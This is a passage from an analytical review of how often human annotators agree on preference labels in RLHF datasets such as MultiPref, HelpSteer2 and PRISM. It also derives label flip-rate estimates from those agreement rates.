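| Closed questions (answer in a given text) | 71.9% | 66–72% |
| Extraction | 73.8% | 68–74% |
| Reasoning over numerical data | 74.3% | 68–74% |

Each kind of task has about 160 pairs, so a gap of two or three points between neighboring rows could easily be sampling error, but the gap of nearly 15 points between the first and last rows is too large for that.

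*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of more than 18,000 pairs for testing reward models. GPT-4's scores determine which response counts as better in each pair, so human agreement is only a check. Three annotators judged 200 pairs, some of them from RewardBench, with no ties allowed. An appendix on human annotation, in which all annotators are undergraduate and graduate students, gives agreement of 70 percent for helpfulness and 86 percent for harmlessness.

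The appendix gives no formula for these rates. If they are the average agreement between two students, they can be compared directly with the 72 percent from the older projects. If they are the share of response pairs on which all three students agreed, the average agreement between two students would be 80 and 91 percent. Unlike annotators in most other projects, the students read ten "key features" of a good answer to the prompt before judging, written by GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and chose the five they considered most important. Sharing a checklist should make students agree more, so 70 percent may overstate how often they would agree without one.

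MT-Bench, a benchmark of multi-turn questions for chat models, has human votes from its own authors and from recruited experts. Jha found 292 comparisons that both groups had judged and kept the 246 on which each group was unanimous. The two groups gave the same verdict on 69.5 percent of them and chose opposite winners on 8.5 percent. On the remaining 22 percent, only one group called a tie. If every comparison with a tie were dropped, agreement would be at most 89 percent. The 69.5 and 89 percent figures cover only the easier comparisons, since Jha had removed those that split either group.

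### New collections of 2025 and 2026

Some teams now rely on experts alone. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 16 experts, all with at least a master's degree, to compare long research reports written by language models. The dataset covers more than 5,000 questions with two reports each. At least three experts judged each pair, and the majority vote became its label.

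Lv and colleagues deliberately made the comparisons hard. They removed reports with evident factual errors or disorganized citations and kept only the two best reports for each question, because a model learns little from a pair with an obvious winner. People tend to disagree more on close pairs, and a majority label does not record whether the vote was unanimous or split two to one. Measuring the noise in these labels therefore requires the experts' individual votes.

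For *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) had three doctoral students label pairs of texts, images, videos, audio clips and 3D objects. Each pair came with a written criterion, and the students judged only which response met it better, or whether the two were tied. The team discarded 23 percent of the items for invalid criteria and another 15 percent for conflicting preferences. If "conflicting" covers every item with a dissenting vote, any two students agreed on average on 87 to 90 percent of the items with valid criteria, depending on whether the 15 percent is a share of all items or of those left after the first cut. If the team kept items with small conflicts, such as one tie against two votes for the same response, the rate was lower. Annotators who apply a given criterion should agree more often than annotators who each decide what "better" means.

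*Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, published in January 2026, reports agreement as weighted kappa, which cannot be compared with a pairwise agreement rate. Six annotators decided which of two images better matched a text prompt. The weighted kappa between two annotators averaged 0.681 and ranged from 0.405 to 0.874. Each pair of images had one intended right answer, and the labels record whether an annotator chose it. If annotators usually chose it, the labels were skewed, and kappa understates the raw agreement.

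*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) measured agreement among experts in visual aesthetics by turning each expert's choices into a ranking and correlating it with the group's ranking. The correlations run from 0.777 to 0.923 for pairwise comparisons and from 0.714 to 0.870 for ratings of single items. Like Nvidia's data on direct preferences, this supports asking for comparisons instead of ratings. But a ranking averages over many choices, so two people can produce nearly the same ranking and still disagree on many individual pairs. In MultiPref, Jha found that experts and crowdworkers ranked the six models identically despite often disagreeing on single pairs.

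### Datasets that yield no rate

Agreement between people can be computed only if two of them judged the same pair and the dataset keeps their labels apart. Several well-known collections fail one of these conditions:

- In PRISM, a dataset of conversations between people and language models, each conversation belongs to one participant, as Jha points out. No second person judged the same responses.
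- Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors question two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, has the same limitation. Its votes yield an agreement rate only if other people judge a sample of the same conversations afterwards.
- The first HelpSteer has one annotator per response.
- HelpSteer2 had several annotators per response, but Nvidia's original release contains only combined scores, without annotator identities. *Diverging Preferences* has since released the individual annotations, with the help of the dataset's creators, so the 0.389 can now be checked.
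- UltraFeedback and Nectar contain preferences from GPT-4 in place of human ones. Repeating GPT-4's judgments would show how consistent GPT-4 is, and nothing about people.

Without agreement rates for PRISM or Arena votes, a developer who trains on either has to estimate its label noise using a rate from another dataset, with different prompts and annotators.

### Does "60 to 75 percent" still describe the field?

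The table shows the newer figures on one scale where conversion is possible. The last column estimates how often two annotators would pick the same response if both had to choose.

| Collection | Published figure | Estimated pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | weighted kappa 0.268 | 59–63% |
| HelpSteer2, preferences derived from ratings | weighted kappa 0.389 | 63–69% |
| HelpSteer2, raw direct preferences | weighted kappa 0.489 | 66–74% |
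| HelpSteer2, filtered direct preferences | weighted kappa 0.843 and 0.878 | none |
| HelpSteer3, filtered | weighted kappa 0.890 | none |
| HREF | 67.0% with the majority of three others | 62–67% |
| RMB, helpfulness | 70%, formula not given | 70%, or 80% if all three had to agree |
| RMB, harmlessness | 86%, formula not given | 86%, or 91% if all three had to agree |
| MT-Bench, authors and experts | 69.5% with ties, easier pairs only | none |
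| *Omni-Reward*, with a written criterion | 15% of items dropped for conflict | up to 87–90% |

When people judge open-ended text by their own sense of quality, agreement is still in the old range. The estimates for MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HREF run from 59 to 74 percent, and RMB's helpfulness rate falls within that range on its more natural reading. Responses have improved greatly since 2019, but annotators do not agree about them noticeably more often. This is not very surprising, because comparing two good models still produces pairs of responses that are close in quality.

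MultiPref and HREF, two newer datasets with varied prompts and less coached labelers, both have agreement rates in the low to mid-60s, close to the 62 to 66 percent of *AlpacaFarm*. The familiar rates of 72 and 73 percent come from OpenAI projects that trained their labelers toward one standard. For a general-purpose dataset with no published rate, 65 percent is a better first guess than 73.

Agreement rates above 80 percent occur on narrower questions, such as which response is less harmful or meets a stated criterion. A weighted kappa above 0.8 on general prompts is a reason to check whether the labels were filtered. Nvidia's raw labels suggest that pairwise agreement before filtering is about 70 percent.

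## Why do annotators disagree, and why do the rates vary?

Published agreement rates vary partly because studies count votes differently. *Style Over Substance* (2023) found that a well-known figure of about 80 percent agreement between automatic judges and crowdworkers excluded ties and inconsistent votes. With those votes included, agreement was about 60 percent. The rest of the variation depends on the pairs being compared, the people judging them, and how firmly each person holds a preference.

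### How close the two responses are

Stiennon and colleagues compared some of the Reddit summaries themselves, so their figures show how difficulty affected agreement within one small group of judges. They agreed with each other about 65 percent of the time on the hardest comparisons and about 80 percent on the easiest. The hardest pairs were two summaries from the same model after reinforcement learning, sampled at a high temperature (a setting that makes the model's word choices more random). The easiest pairs set a summary from a model tuned only on human-written examples against the summary that the poster had written. Corrected for chance, these rates are 0.30 and 0.60, so agreement beyond chance was twice as high on the easiest pairs.

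The labelers' agreement with the researchers ranged more widely, from about 65 to 85 percent. The lower figure is for the least skilled labelers on the hardest pairs, and the upper figure is for the most skilled labelers on the easiest pairs. Since the researchers' own range is 15 points wide, difficulty probably accounts for most of the labelers' 20-point range.

A few pairs in this corpus have many votes, and they show how much agreement can vary from pair to pair. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reproduces two comparisons, each judged by 22 people. On one, they split 11 to 11 over two summaries that ask almost the same question about a road trip. On the other, all 22 rejected a summary containing a sentence that makes little sense. These examples were chosen to be extreme, but if every pair divided people in the same proportion, about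 83 to 17 to give 72 percent agreement, a pair with 22 votes would split evenly only about three times in 10,000.

A high agreement rate may therefore mean just that the pairs were easy, and easy pairs alone do not make the best training data. The same paper describes four reward models, each trained on a different set of 2,000 pairs: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a sample that kept the corpus's range of agreement, and a random sample. The model trained on the lowest-agreement pairs learned most slowly, and the one trained on the full range reached the highest accuracy on new pairs.

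Jha found no effect of this kind in MultiPref, where two experts and two crowdworkers judged each pair. Jha sorted the pairs into thirds by the quality gap between the two models that wrote the responses, and counted how often the experts' verdict differed from the crowdworkers'. The rate was 48.1 percent for the most closely matched models, 50.3 percent for the middle third, and 51.4 percent for the most widely separated. If close responses cause disagreement, the rate should have fallen as the gap widened.

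However, the gap between two models is a poor measure of the gap between two responses. The win rates of the six models span only about 20 points, and five of the six lie within 9 points of each other. If a stronger model won 60 percent of its comparisons with a weaker one, and nothing else distinguished the pairs, two people would agree only 52 percent of the time. Nearly all the agreement in MultiPref must come from differences between individual responses, which sorting by model misses. Jha's flat result means which models are compared barely predicts where the two groups will differ. It doesn't contradict the 15-point range among Stiennon's researchers, who compared kinds of pairs that differed much more.

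### Who labels

In an August 2026 preprint, Jha, an independent researcher and the sole author, mainly examined whether experts and crowdworkers prefer different responses. The analysis starts with the 2,885 MultiPref pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The two groups gave different verdicts on 23.6 percent of these pairs. They chose opposite winners on 9.2 percent of the pairs, and on 14.4 percent one group called a tie and the other did not.

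These pairs are only 27.6 percent of the dataset. On the rest, at least one group was split. Each group has two people, so a split leaves no majority and a rule has to decide the group's verdict. Jha tried several rules. In the table, A and B are the two responses as the annotators saw them.

| When a group's two members differ, its verdict is | Groups differ | Groups name opposite winners |
|---|---|---|
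| No rule: only pairs on which both groups are unanimous | 23.6% | 9.2% |
| Always a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% |
| B if either chose B, otherwise a tie | 36.6% | 9.4% |
| A if either chose A, otherwise a tie | 49.8% | 16.8% |
| A if either chose A, otherwise B | 44.9% | 29.8% |

The share of opposite winners ranges from 2.5 to 29.8 percent on the same labels. The two lowest values in that column, 2.5 and 9.2 percent, come from the same roughly 265 pairs. If every split becomes a tie, only unanimous groups can name opposite winners. They do so in about 265 pairs, which is 9.2 percent of 2,885 pairs or 2.5 percent of all 10,461.

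The 29.8 percent comes largely from the rule. MultiPref's annotators chose B 1.78 times as often as A. If one expert picks A while the other expert and both crowdworkers pick B, the last rule in the table records A for the experts and B for the crowdworkers. The pair then counts as a reversal even though three of the four people agreed. It's also unclear which rule produced the three rates in the comparison by quality gap. They average about 50 percent, which is closer to the 49.8 percent in the table than to the 44.9 percent from the rule that Jha reports using.

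Even the 9.2 percent need not reflect a difference between experts and crowdworkers, because two groups drawn at random from a single pool could produce similar results. Suppose that, on every pair, two-thirds of the pool give one verdict and a sixth give each of the other two. Two people then match half the time, which is what Jha measured for the experts. If each group has two people, the groups will differ in about 20 percent of the cases where both are unanimous. They will name opposite winners in about 10 percent of those cases if the most common verdict is a winner, not a tie. Jha's corresponding figures are 23.6 and 9.2 percent.

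If groups of annotators really differ, agreement should be lower between the groups than within each one. This was true of the Reddit summaries in OpenAI's 2019 project, but not of Stiennon's coached labelers a year later.

In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, a trained in-house group and annotators hired from the general public agreed on 70 percent of pairs, counting ties. For "good" and "bad" verdicts only, 77 percent matched and 6.5 percent were opposite. The remaining 16.5 percent must be pairs that one group still called "same". When both groups picked a winner, they agreed 92 percent of the time (77 out of 83.5). Training had little effect on which response people chose when they saw a clear difference, though it may have affected how often they saw one. The paper gives no agreement rates within either group, so it is unclear whether the public annotators were less consistent.

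Automatic judges agree with different groups in different datasets, so they do not settle which group is right. For the same paper, GPT-4 judged 85 pairs, a selection weighted toward those on which the groups had differed. It matched the trained annotators on 64 percent of them and the public annotators on 44 percent. On MultiPref, Jha ran three open-weight models as judges, and all three matched the crowdworkers' majority more often than the experts', by 4 to 7 points.

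Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed 63 percent of the time, which left open whether the two groups applied different standards. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, collected new labels for some of Anthropic's data from a different group. Two people judged each of 720 published pairs, half from the "helpful" portion and half from the "harmless" one. The 33 annotators were students on a graduate computer science course who had attended a one-hour training session. The instructions asked about "quality" and deliberately did not define it.

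Two students gave the same verdict (first response, second response or no preference) on 59 percent of pairs and opposite verdicts on 19 percent. On the other 22 percent, one of them had no preference. Since 20 percent of individual verdicts were "no preference", both students must have had no preference on about 9 percent of pairs. If undecided students had flipped a coin, as a forced choice would in effect make them do, they would have agreed on about 66 percent of pairs. So two people with the same background and training agree about as often on this data as Anthropic's researchers did with its crowdworkers. Different standards may have contributed to Anthropic's low rate, but the difficulty of the pairs seems enough to explain most of it.

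### What people disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* examines why annotators disagreed on pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Researchers drew up a list of ten causes from 100 contested pairs per dataset. Three researchers then coded 50 more pairs from each dataset to test whether they could apply the list consistently. Because a pair can have several causes, the shares of pairs with each cause add up to about 160 percent in each dataset.

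| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt has more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Refusing on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Refusing because the model says it lacks the ability | 4% | 4% |
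| Refusals | One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False claims, broken output and other mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |

Response length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Annotators tend to prefer longer responses, but individuals often want different amounts of detail. In one MultiPref example, a person asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and one model answers in 356 words and the other in 53. The paper attributes over 75 percent of disagreements to factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt, and concludes that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than annotators' mistakes.

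The coding supports that conclusion less strongly than the percentages suggest. The list of causes has no entry for an annotator who misread the prompt or clicked without thinking, because a coder cannot see this in the text of two responses. The "errors" in the table are the models' errors, which some annotators missed or forgave. Two responses also almost always differ in length or layout, so a coder who looks for a sensible reason will usually find one, even where the real cause was haste. The coders worked only with contested pairs, so their results cannot show whether differences in length are more common in those pairs than in pairs on which everyone agreed. They also agreed only moderately on the causes, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when the whole set of causes had to match.

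The same paper has better evidence that annotators' preferences really differ. On 11 percent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one annotator significantly preferred the first response and another significantly preferred the second. People who hesitate between two similar responses should rarely produce strong votes in both directions. The HelpSteer2 percentage is less reliable because those preferences were calculated by subtracting one response's rating from the other's.

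Elsewhere, most disagreement is mild. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people compared research ideas generated by language models. They gave the same verdict 44 percent of the time and picked opposite winners 10 percent of the time. In the remaining 46 percent, one picked a winner and the other called a tie. When both picked a winner, they agreed at most 81 percent of the time (44 out of 54). The overall agreement rate is therefore 44 percent if a winner against a tie counts as disagreement, and 90 percent if it doesn't.

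### Do people repeat their own choices?

If a person judges the same pair twice and chooses a different answer the second time, differences between people cannot be the reason. Few projects have had people judge preference pairs twice, but *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test. Participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to facts about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

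Participants chose the same response again on 51 of the 75 pairs, or 68 percent. A person with an 80 percent chance of choosing one particular response in each pair, independently each time, would also repeat their choice 68 percent of the time. Participants who had first called a response "much better" chose it again on 74 percent of pairs, against 59 percent for "slightly better". This 15-point difference is in the expected direction, but with 46 and 29 pairs in the two groups, it is only about 1.4 standard errors.

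The 68 percent consistency rate probably makes reversals look more common than they were. Participants had picked a winner in all 75 pairs the first time, so calling a tie the second time counted as inconsistent. Across the whole study, 18 percent of verdicts were ties. If the repeats had the same share, participants reversed themselves on about 14 percent of pairs, and when they picked a winner both times, they chose the same one 83 percent of the time.

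Dsouza and Kovatchev had students judge each pair both by comparing the responses directly and, at a different time, by rating each response from 1 to 5. A student's direct choice matched the choice implied by their own ratings on 60 percent of pairs and contradicted it on 12 percent. Two different students contradicted each other on 19 percent of pairs when both compared directly and on 14 percent when their choices came from ratings. So the students contradicted themselves 63 to 86 percent as often as they contradicted one another.

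Changing the format may have changed what the students paid attention to, which is how Dsouza and Kovatchev interpret the result. They also found that most pairs with strong disagreement in one format did not have it in the other. The overlap was 25 percent, compared with about 11 percent expected by chance for sets of that size. They infer that ambiguity depends more on the design of the task than on the pair. But only two people judged each pair, and two people drawn from the 22 who split evenly over the road trip would agree about half the time. Repeating the same format with the same students might also have produced a different set of contested pairs, and the experiment did not test this.

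### Separating the two kinds of disagreement

With repeated judgments on the same items, one can divide disagreement into a part within people and a part between them. Suppose that on a given pair each person chooses response *a* with some personal probability *q*, independently each time. Let *S* be the rate at which people match their own earlier choice and *A* the rate at which two people match. Then

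$$1 - A = (1 - S) + 2\,\mathrm{Var}(q)$$

where the variance is taken across people and averaged over pairs. The first term on the right is the disagreement that would remain if everyone were compared only with themselves. The second comes from people who lean different ways. If everyone had the same *q*, the variance would be zero and people would agree with others exactly as often as with themselves.

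*Consistency is Key* (2023) reports both rates, though for language tasks with two or three possible labels rather than for preference pairs. Sixteen crowdworkers labeled 50 items in each of four tasks, then labeled them again two weeks later. The researchers had picked items on which earlier annotators disagreed. The last column gives the result of the formula, which also works for three labels if one adds up the variances of all the label probabilities.

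| Task | Two people agree | A person agrees with their earlier label | Share of disagreement within people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% | 81% |
| Is the text positive, negative or objective? | 63.6% | 69.2% | 85% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 58.6% | 72.6% | 66% |
| Does a word refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% | 82% |
| All four | 66.7% | 74.2% | 77% |

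About three-quarters of the disagreement between two people would also appear if each were compared with their own earlier answers. The true share may be higher, because people who remember their first label tend to repeat it and so look more consistent than they are. Real changes of opinion over the two weeks have the opposite effect. Judgments of offensiveness, which one might expect to depend most on personal values, have almost the same share as the grammatical question about reference. The logical inference task leaves the most room for differences between people.

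The researchers hoped to identify subjective items by low agreement between people but high self-agreement, and ambiguous items by low agreement on both. To test this, two experts labeled each item as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but their labels did not explain the agreement rates. The experts also agreed little with each other, with scores from 0.02 to 0.47 depending on the task. This weakens the interpretation of individual items but does not affect the arithmetic in the table.

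### Unstable answers and missing preferences

An annotator may be inconsistent through carelessness or because they have no settled preference, a possibility that *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) supports with survey research. When researchers ask people the same political question months apart, many give unrelated answers, because they had no opinion and made one up to be cooperative. Others form a preference on the spot from whatever is most noticeable.

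Their evidence comes from ratings of single items. In PRISM, they looked for near-identical exchanges that the same person had rated more than once on a 100-point scale. Scores differed by 15 points or more on 136 of 683 such pairs, or 20 percent. One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The median participant was inconsistent on 56 percent of their pairs. The overall rate can be this much lower only if a few consistent people contributed many of the 683 pairs.

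Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are, to compare how the same person rated prompts with the same meaning but different wording. In 16.7 percent of these comparisons, the person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated instructions for overriding a nuclear reactor's controls 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

They then sorted 44 cases in which a PRISM participant had given identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 to having no preference, 14 to preferences constructed on the spot, 4 to confusion about the task, and 1 to a real but unsettled view. These proportions are weak evidence of what participants were thinking, because the cases were classified mainly by the content of the exchange. An inconsistent rating of a greeting, for example, counts as a missing preference because greetings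 give people little to have a preference about. The 44 cases also include only inconsistent ratings, so they can't show how often people rate the same exchange consistently.

These results may not carry over directly to preference pairs, because ratings can drift without changing choices. Someone who rates both responses 20 points higher on a good day still prefers the same one. Ghafouri and colleagues expect stable preferences where one response is clearly better, and they accept that a person who picks one response in 75 percent of contexts has a weak preference worth training on. Such a person would match their own earlier choice only 62.5 percent of the time.

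The same work shows that inconsistency does not always average out. PluriHarms annotators with above-median inconsistency rated prompts 13 points less harmful than the others, and removing the most inconsistent ones changed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. Careless annotators who drift toward the middle of the scale would produce this pattern if most prompts were plainly harmful, and annotators with less settled views on harm might produce it too. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits did little to explain who was inconsistent, so a project could not have screened these people out in advance.

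### Error, or a real difference in what people want

"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" (Stiennon et al., 2020) has the strongest evidence that disagreement is error. Its researchers agreed about 95 percent of the time on comparisons they had discussed with each other, and 65 to 80 percent of the time on others. If discussion revealed a false detail that one person had missed, the original disagreement was a mistake that more care would have prevented. This explanation suits summaries because a reader can check them against the original post.

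But two people may also agree after discussion because one defers to the other, or because they settle on a convention, such as favoring coverage over brevity, that other people would reject. These researchers were colleagues writing a shared set of instructions. The paper does not report how many pairs they discussed or how they chose them. A more telling experiment would have two groups discuss the same pairs separately. If the groups reached the same verdicts, discussion had removed mistakes. If each group agreed internally but the two groups differed, discussion had created conventions. Stiennon and colleagues report no such test.

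Collecting more votes also raised agreement. On pairs with enough shared labels, the majority of three labelers matched the researchers 77 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a single labeler. The formula used earlier to convert *AlpacaFarm*'s rate predicts 78 percent if every pair divides people in the same proportion, and no gain if pairs are either unanimous or evenly split. The measured gain is close to the upper end, so people lean one way on most contested pairs, and a few extra votes reveal the direction. Extra votes are useful to a developer, but the gain doesn't show whether disagreement comes from mistakes or from differences in taste, because a majority vote overrides both scattered mistakes and minority tastes.

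The evidence suggests that disagreement on open-ended prompts comes from both unstable choices and stable differences between people or groups, with unstable choices playing a large part. The evidence for instability includes the 14 to 32 percent of choices that participants failed to repeat after three days, the students' contradictions of their own ratings, and the three-quarters share in the language tasks. *Diverging Preferences* therefore probably goes too far in attributing most disagreement to individual taste, since people with no firm view on length will also disagree about it. But the strong opposing votes in MultiPref, and the 2019 labelers who agreed with one another more than with the authors, are hard to explain without some stable differences.

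Repeated judgments could measure how much disagreement comes from people changing their own answers and how much from stable differences between people, but they could not explain either. A person who changes sides may have been inattentive or may have found the responses equally good, and better pay, slower work or attention checks would help only with inattention. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persisted among annotators who passed attention checks, so inattention is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A stable difference between two people may also come from how they read the instructions rather than from taste. Someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will choose consistently but keep disagreeing with someone who reads it as "supportive". Clearer instructions would remove that disagreement, but not a real difference in taste.

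The large, widely used preference datasets rarely show the same person the same output twice, so they can't be used to measure how consistently each annotator rates. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms for this reason.

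## What label error rate does an agreement rate imply?

An agreement rate measures how often two labels match, but a developer who trains on one label per pair wants to know how often that label is wrong. Without an answer key, the only reference that agreement data can supply for judging a label is the pool preference, the response that most of the annotator pool would choose. The flip rate is the probability that a single label contradicts the pool preference.

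A flipped label can come from inattention or from a sincere minority preference, and an agreement rate does not show which. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) describes a "subjective model" in which every label is a valid judgment and labels vary only because people differ. Under this model, a flip is not an error. Whatever its cause, a flip has the same effect on training, because the label favors the response that most people like less.

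### One flip rate for every pair

Suppose that every annotator contradicts the pool preference with the same probability *e* on every pair, independently of the others. Two annotators agree when both match the pool preference or both contradict it, so

$$A = (1-e)^2 + e^2 = 1 - 2e + 2e^2$$

Solving for *e* gives

$$e = \frac{1 - \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

The equation has another solution, in which annotators contradict the pool preference more than half the time, but the definition of the pool preference rules it out.

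If two annotators label the same 1,000 pairs and each has a flip rate of 16.1 percent, meaning that 16.1 percent of their labels contradict the pool preference, they will both match the pool preference on about 704 pairs and both contradict it on about 26. They therefore agree on about 730 pairs, or 73 percent. On the other 270, exactly one of them contradicts the pool preference.

| Pairwise agreement | Disagreement | Flip rate |
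|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 27.6% |
| 63% | 37% | 24.5% |
| 66% | 34% | 21.7% |
| 73% | 27% | 16.1% |
| 75% | 25% | 14.6% |
| 77% | 23% | 13.3% |

Under this model, 73 percent agreement implies that fewer than 27 percent of labels are wrong, because either annotator can cause a disagreement. If one annotator always matched the pool preference, the other's error rate would be 27 percent.

Papers that cite agreement rates as evidence of noise often don't convert them to error rates. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), for example, cites agreement rates of 76 and 73 percent when discussing how much noise a preference dataset might contain, then models noise by swapping a share of the labels. Subtracting the agreement rates from 100 suggests swapping 24 to 27 percent of labels, whereas the formula suggests 14 to 16 percent.

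The formula is a special case of a published result. Bucarelli, Cassano and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Inter-rater Agreement for Classification in the Presence of Noisy Labels*, derive the error rate of a label from Cohen's kappa when there are *C* equally common classes:

$$e = \left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)\left(1 - \sqrt{\kappa}\right)$$

With two classes, kappa is 2*A* − 1 and the two formulas are identical. The result assumes that all annotators have the same error rate, that their errors are independent once the true class is known, and that wrong answers spread evenly over the other classes.

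The four-class version applies to OpenAI's 2019 project, in which labelers chose one of four texts. Labelers agreed with each other 38 percent of the time on sentiment and 46 percent on summaries, which gives error rates of 44 and 35 percent, respectively. The two authors agreed with each other 61 percent of the time on summaries, which gives an error rate of 23 percent. A labeler guessing at random would miss the text the labeler pool favors 75 percent of the time.

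Sampling error in the agreement rate produces an error of similar size in the flip rate. A one-point change in agreement moves the flip rate by about 0.7 points near 73 percent agreement and by about one point near 63 percent. InstructGPT's agreement rate of 72.6 ± 1.5 percent therefore implies a flip rate of 16.4 ± 1.1 percent.

Dropping ties introduces an error that the published margins of error do not include. Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons on which either labeler was indifferent. Their labelers agreed on 72 percent of the rest, which implies a flip rate of 16.8 percent. If they dropped one comparison in ten, and labelers forced to choose on those would have agreed half the time, agreement across all comparisons would have been 69.8 percent and the flip rate 18.5 percent.

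### When some pairs are harder than others

People split evenly on some pairs and agree unanimously on others, so a single flip rate for all pairs cannot be right. Take a pair on which a share *p* of the pool prefers the first response, and let *x* = |2*p* − 1| be the margin of the pool's preference. An even split has a margin of 0, an 80 to 20 split has 0.6, and a unanimous pool has 1. On that pair,

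$$\text{two annotators agree: } \frac{1 + x^2}{2}, \qquad \text{one label is a flip: } \frac{1 - x}{2}$$

A dataset's agreement rate depends on the mean of *x*², while its flip rate depends on the mean of *x*, so two datasets can have the same agreement rate but different flip rates.

At 73 percent agreement, the mean of *x*² is 0.46. If every pair is equally hard, each has a margin of √0.46 = 0.68, so the pool splits 84 to 16 on every pair and the flip rate is 16 percent, as before. Alternatively, the pool might be unanimous on 46 percent of the pairs and evenly split on the other 54 percent. The unanimous pairs then have no flips, and counting half of the labels on the evenly split pairs as flips gives an overall rate of 27 percent.

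No other mixture can fall outside these two values. Since *x* lies between 0 and 1, its square is never larger than *x* itself, so the mean of *x* is at least the mean of *x*². The mean of *x* also cannot exceed the square root of the mean of *x*², because a variance cannot be negative. Together these give

$$\frac{1 - \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2} \;\le\; \text{flip rate} \;\le\; 1 - A$$

At 73 percent agreement, the flip rate is between 16 and 27 percent, and at 63 percent agreement it is between 24.5 and 37 percent. The upper limit is 100 percent minus the agreement rate, and the flip rate reaches it only if annotators are either unanimous or evenly split on every pair.

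Real data should lie between the extremes. A convenient middle case assumes that *p* follows a Beta distribution, here a smooth curve between 0 and 1 that is symmetric around one half. The agreement rate then determines the shape of the curve. At 66.7 percent agreement the curve is flat, so every split of the pool is equally common, and the flip rate is 25 percent. The flip rate is 20 percent at 73 percent agreement and 28 percent at 63 percent agreement.

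In simulations, researchers often flip labels more frequently when the two responses have similar scores. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) sets the chance of a correct label to the logistic function of βΔ*r*, where Δ*r* is the gap between the two scores and β is the annotator's quality. Labels are random at β = 0 and approach perfect accuracy as β grows. The paper's default of β = 1 gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula, under which two annotators would agree on 61 percent of pairs with a score gap of 1.

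In this kind of simulation, the share of labels that noise could flip may be far larger than the share it does flip. *ABC-Align* (2026) computes a quality score from 20 random features and adds normally distributed noise to the difference between two responses. According to the paper, the noise makes roughly 30 percent of pairs ambiguous, meaning that the noisy label can differ from the correct one, and this is "a realistic level of annotator disagreement". But the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, compared with about 6.3 for the quality differences, so it would flip only about 2.5 percent of labels, and two annotators with independent noise would agree on about 96 percent of pairs.

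### Carelessness and close calls look alike

A low margin can mean that the pool has divided tastes or that its members are careless. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models an annotator who judges each pair carefully with probability η and otherwise tosses a coin. Careless labels shrink every margin by the factor η, so

$$2A - 1 = \eta^2 \times \text{mean of } x^2$$

where *x* is now the margin among careful judgments. An agreement rate fixes only the product. At 73 percent agreement, annotators might be careful all the time and agree 73 percent of the time because the pairs are hard. They might be careful on 90 percent of pairs, in which case two careful people would agree 78 percent of the time. Or they might be careful on only 68 percent of pairs, and careful people would then always agree.

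Separating the two requires information beyond the agreement rate. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) uses the model's own predictions. It assumes that something reverses each recorded preference with a fixed probability ε, so a response that careful judges would choose with probability *p* receives the label with probability

$$q = \varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,p$$

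This shrinks every margin by 1 − 2ε, just as coin tosses shrink it by η. The method fits a reward model to most of the comparisons and estimates ε on the rest, because an estimate from the same comparisons would be too low. Any such estimate depends on the reward model, because a well-founded label may look like a reversal if the model does not capture why people prefer one response.

A fixed reversal rate may be too simple. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) also assumes Bradley–Terry choices but lets the probability of a reversal depend on the content and on how the two responses relate to each other. If distracted annotators make most of their mistakes on long or similar responses, those mistakes do not shrink every margin by the same factor, and the equation with η no longer holds.

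### What three labels can show

A majority vote carries information about how difficulty varies across pairs that a pairwise agreement rate lacks. If the annotator pool has the same moderate lean on every pair, extra votes help show which response it prefers. If the pool is unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, extra votes add nothing, because one label is enough for the unanimous pairs and the split pairs have no majority preference.

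The size of the gain follows from the margin. When the pool prefers a response with share *p*, the majority of three people chooses it with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). In terms of the margin, the vote of three behaves like a single person whose margin is

$$x_3 = \frac{x(3 - x^2)}{2}$$

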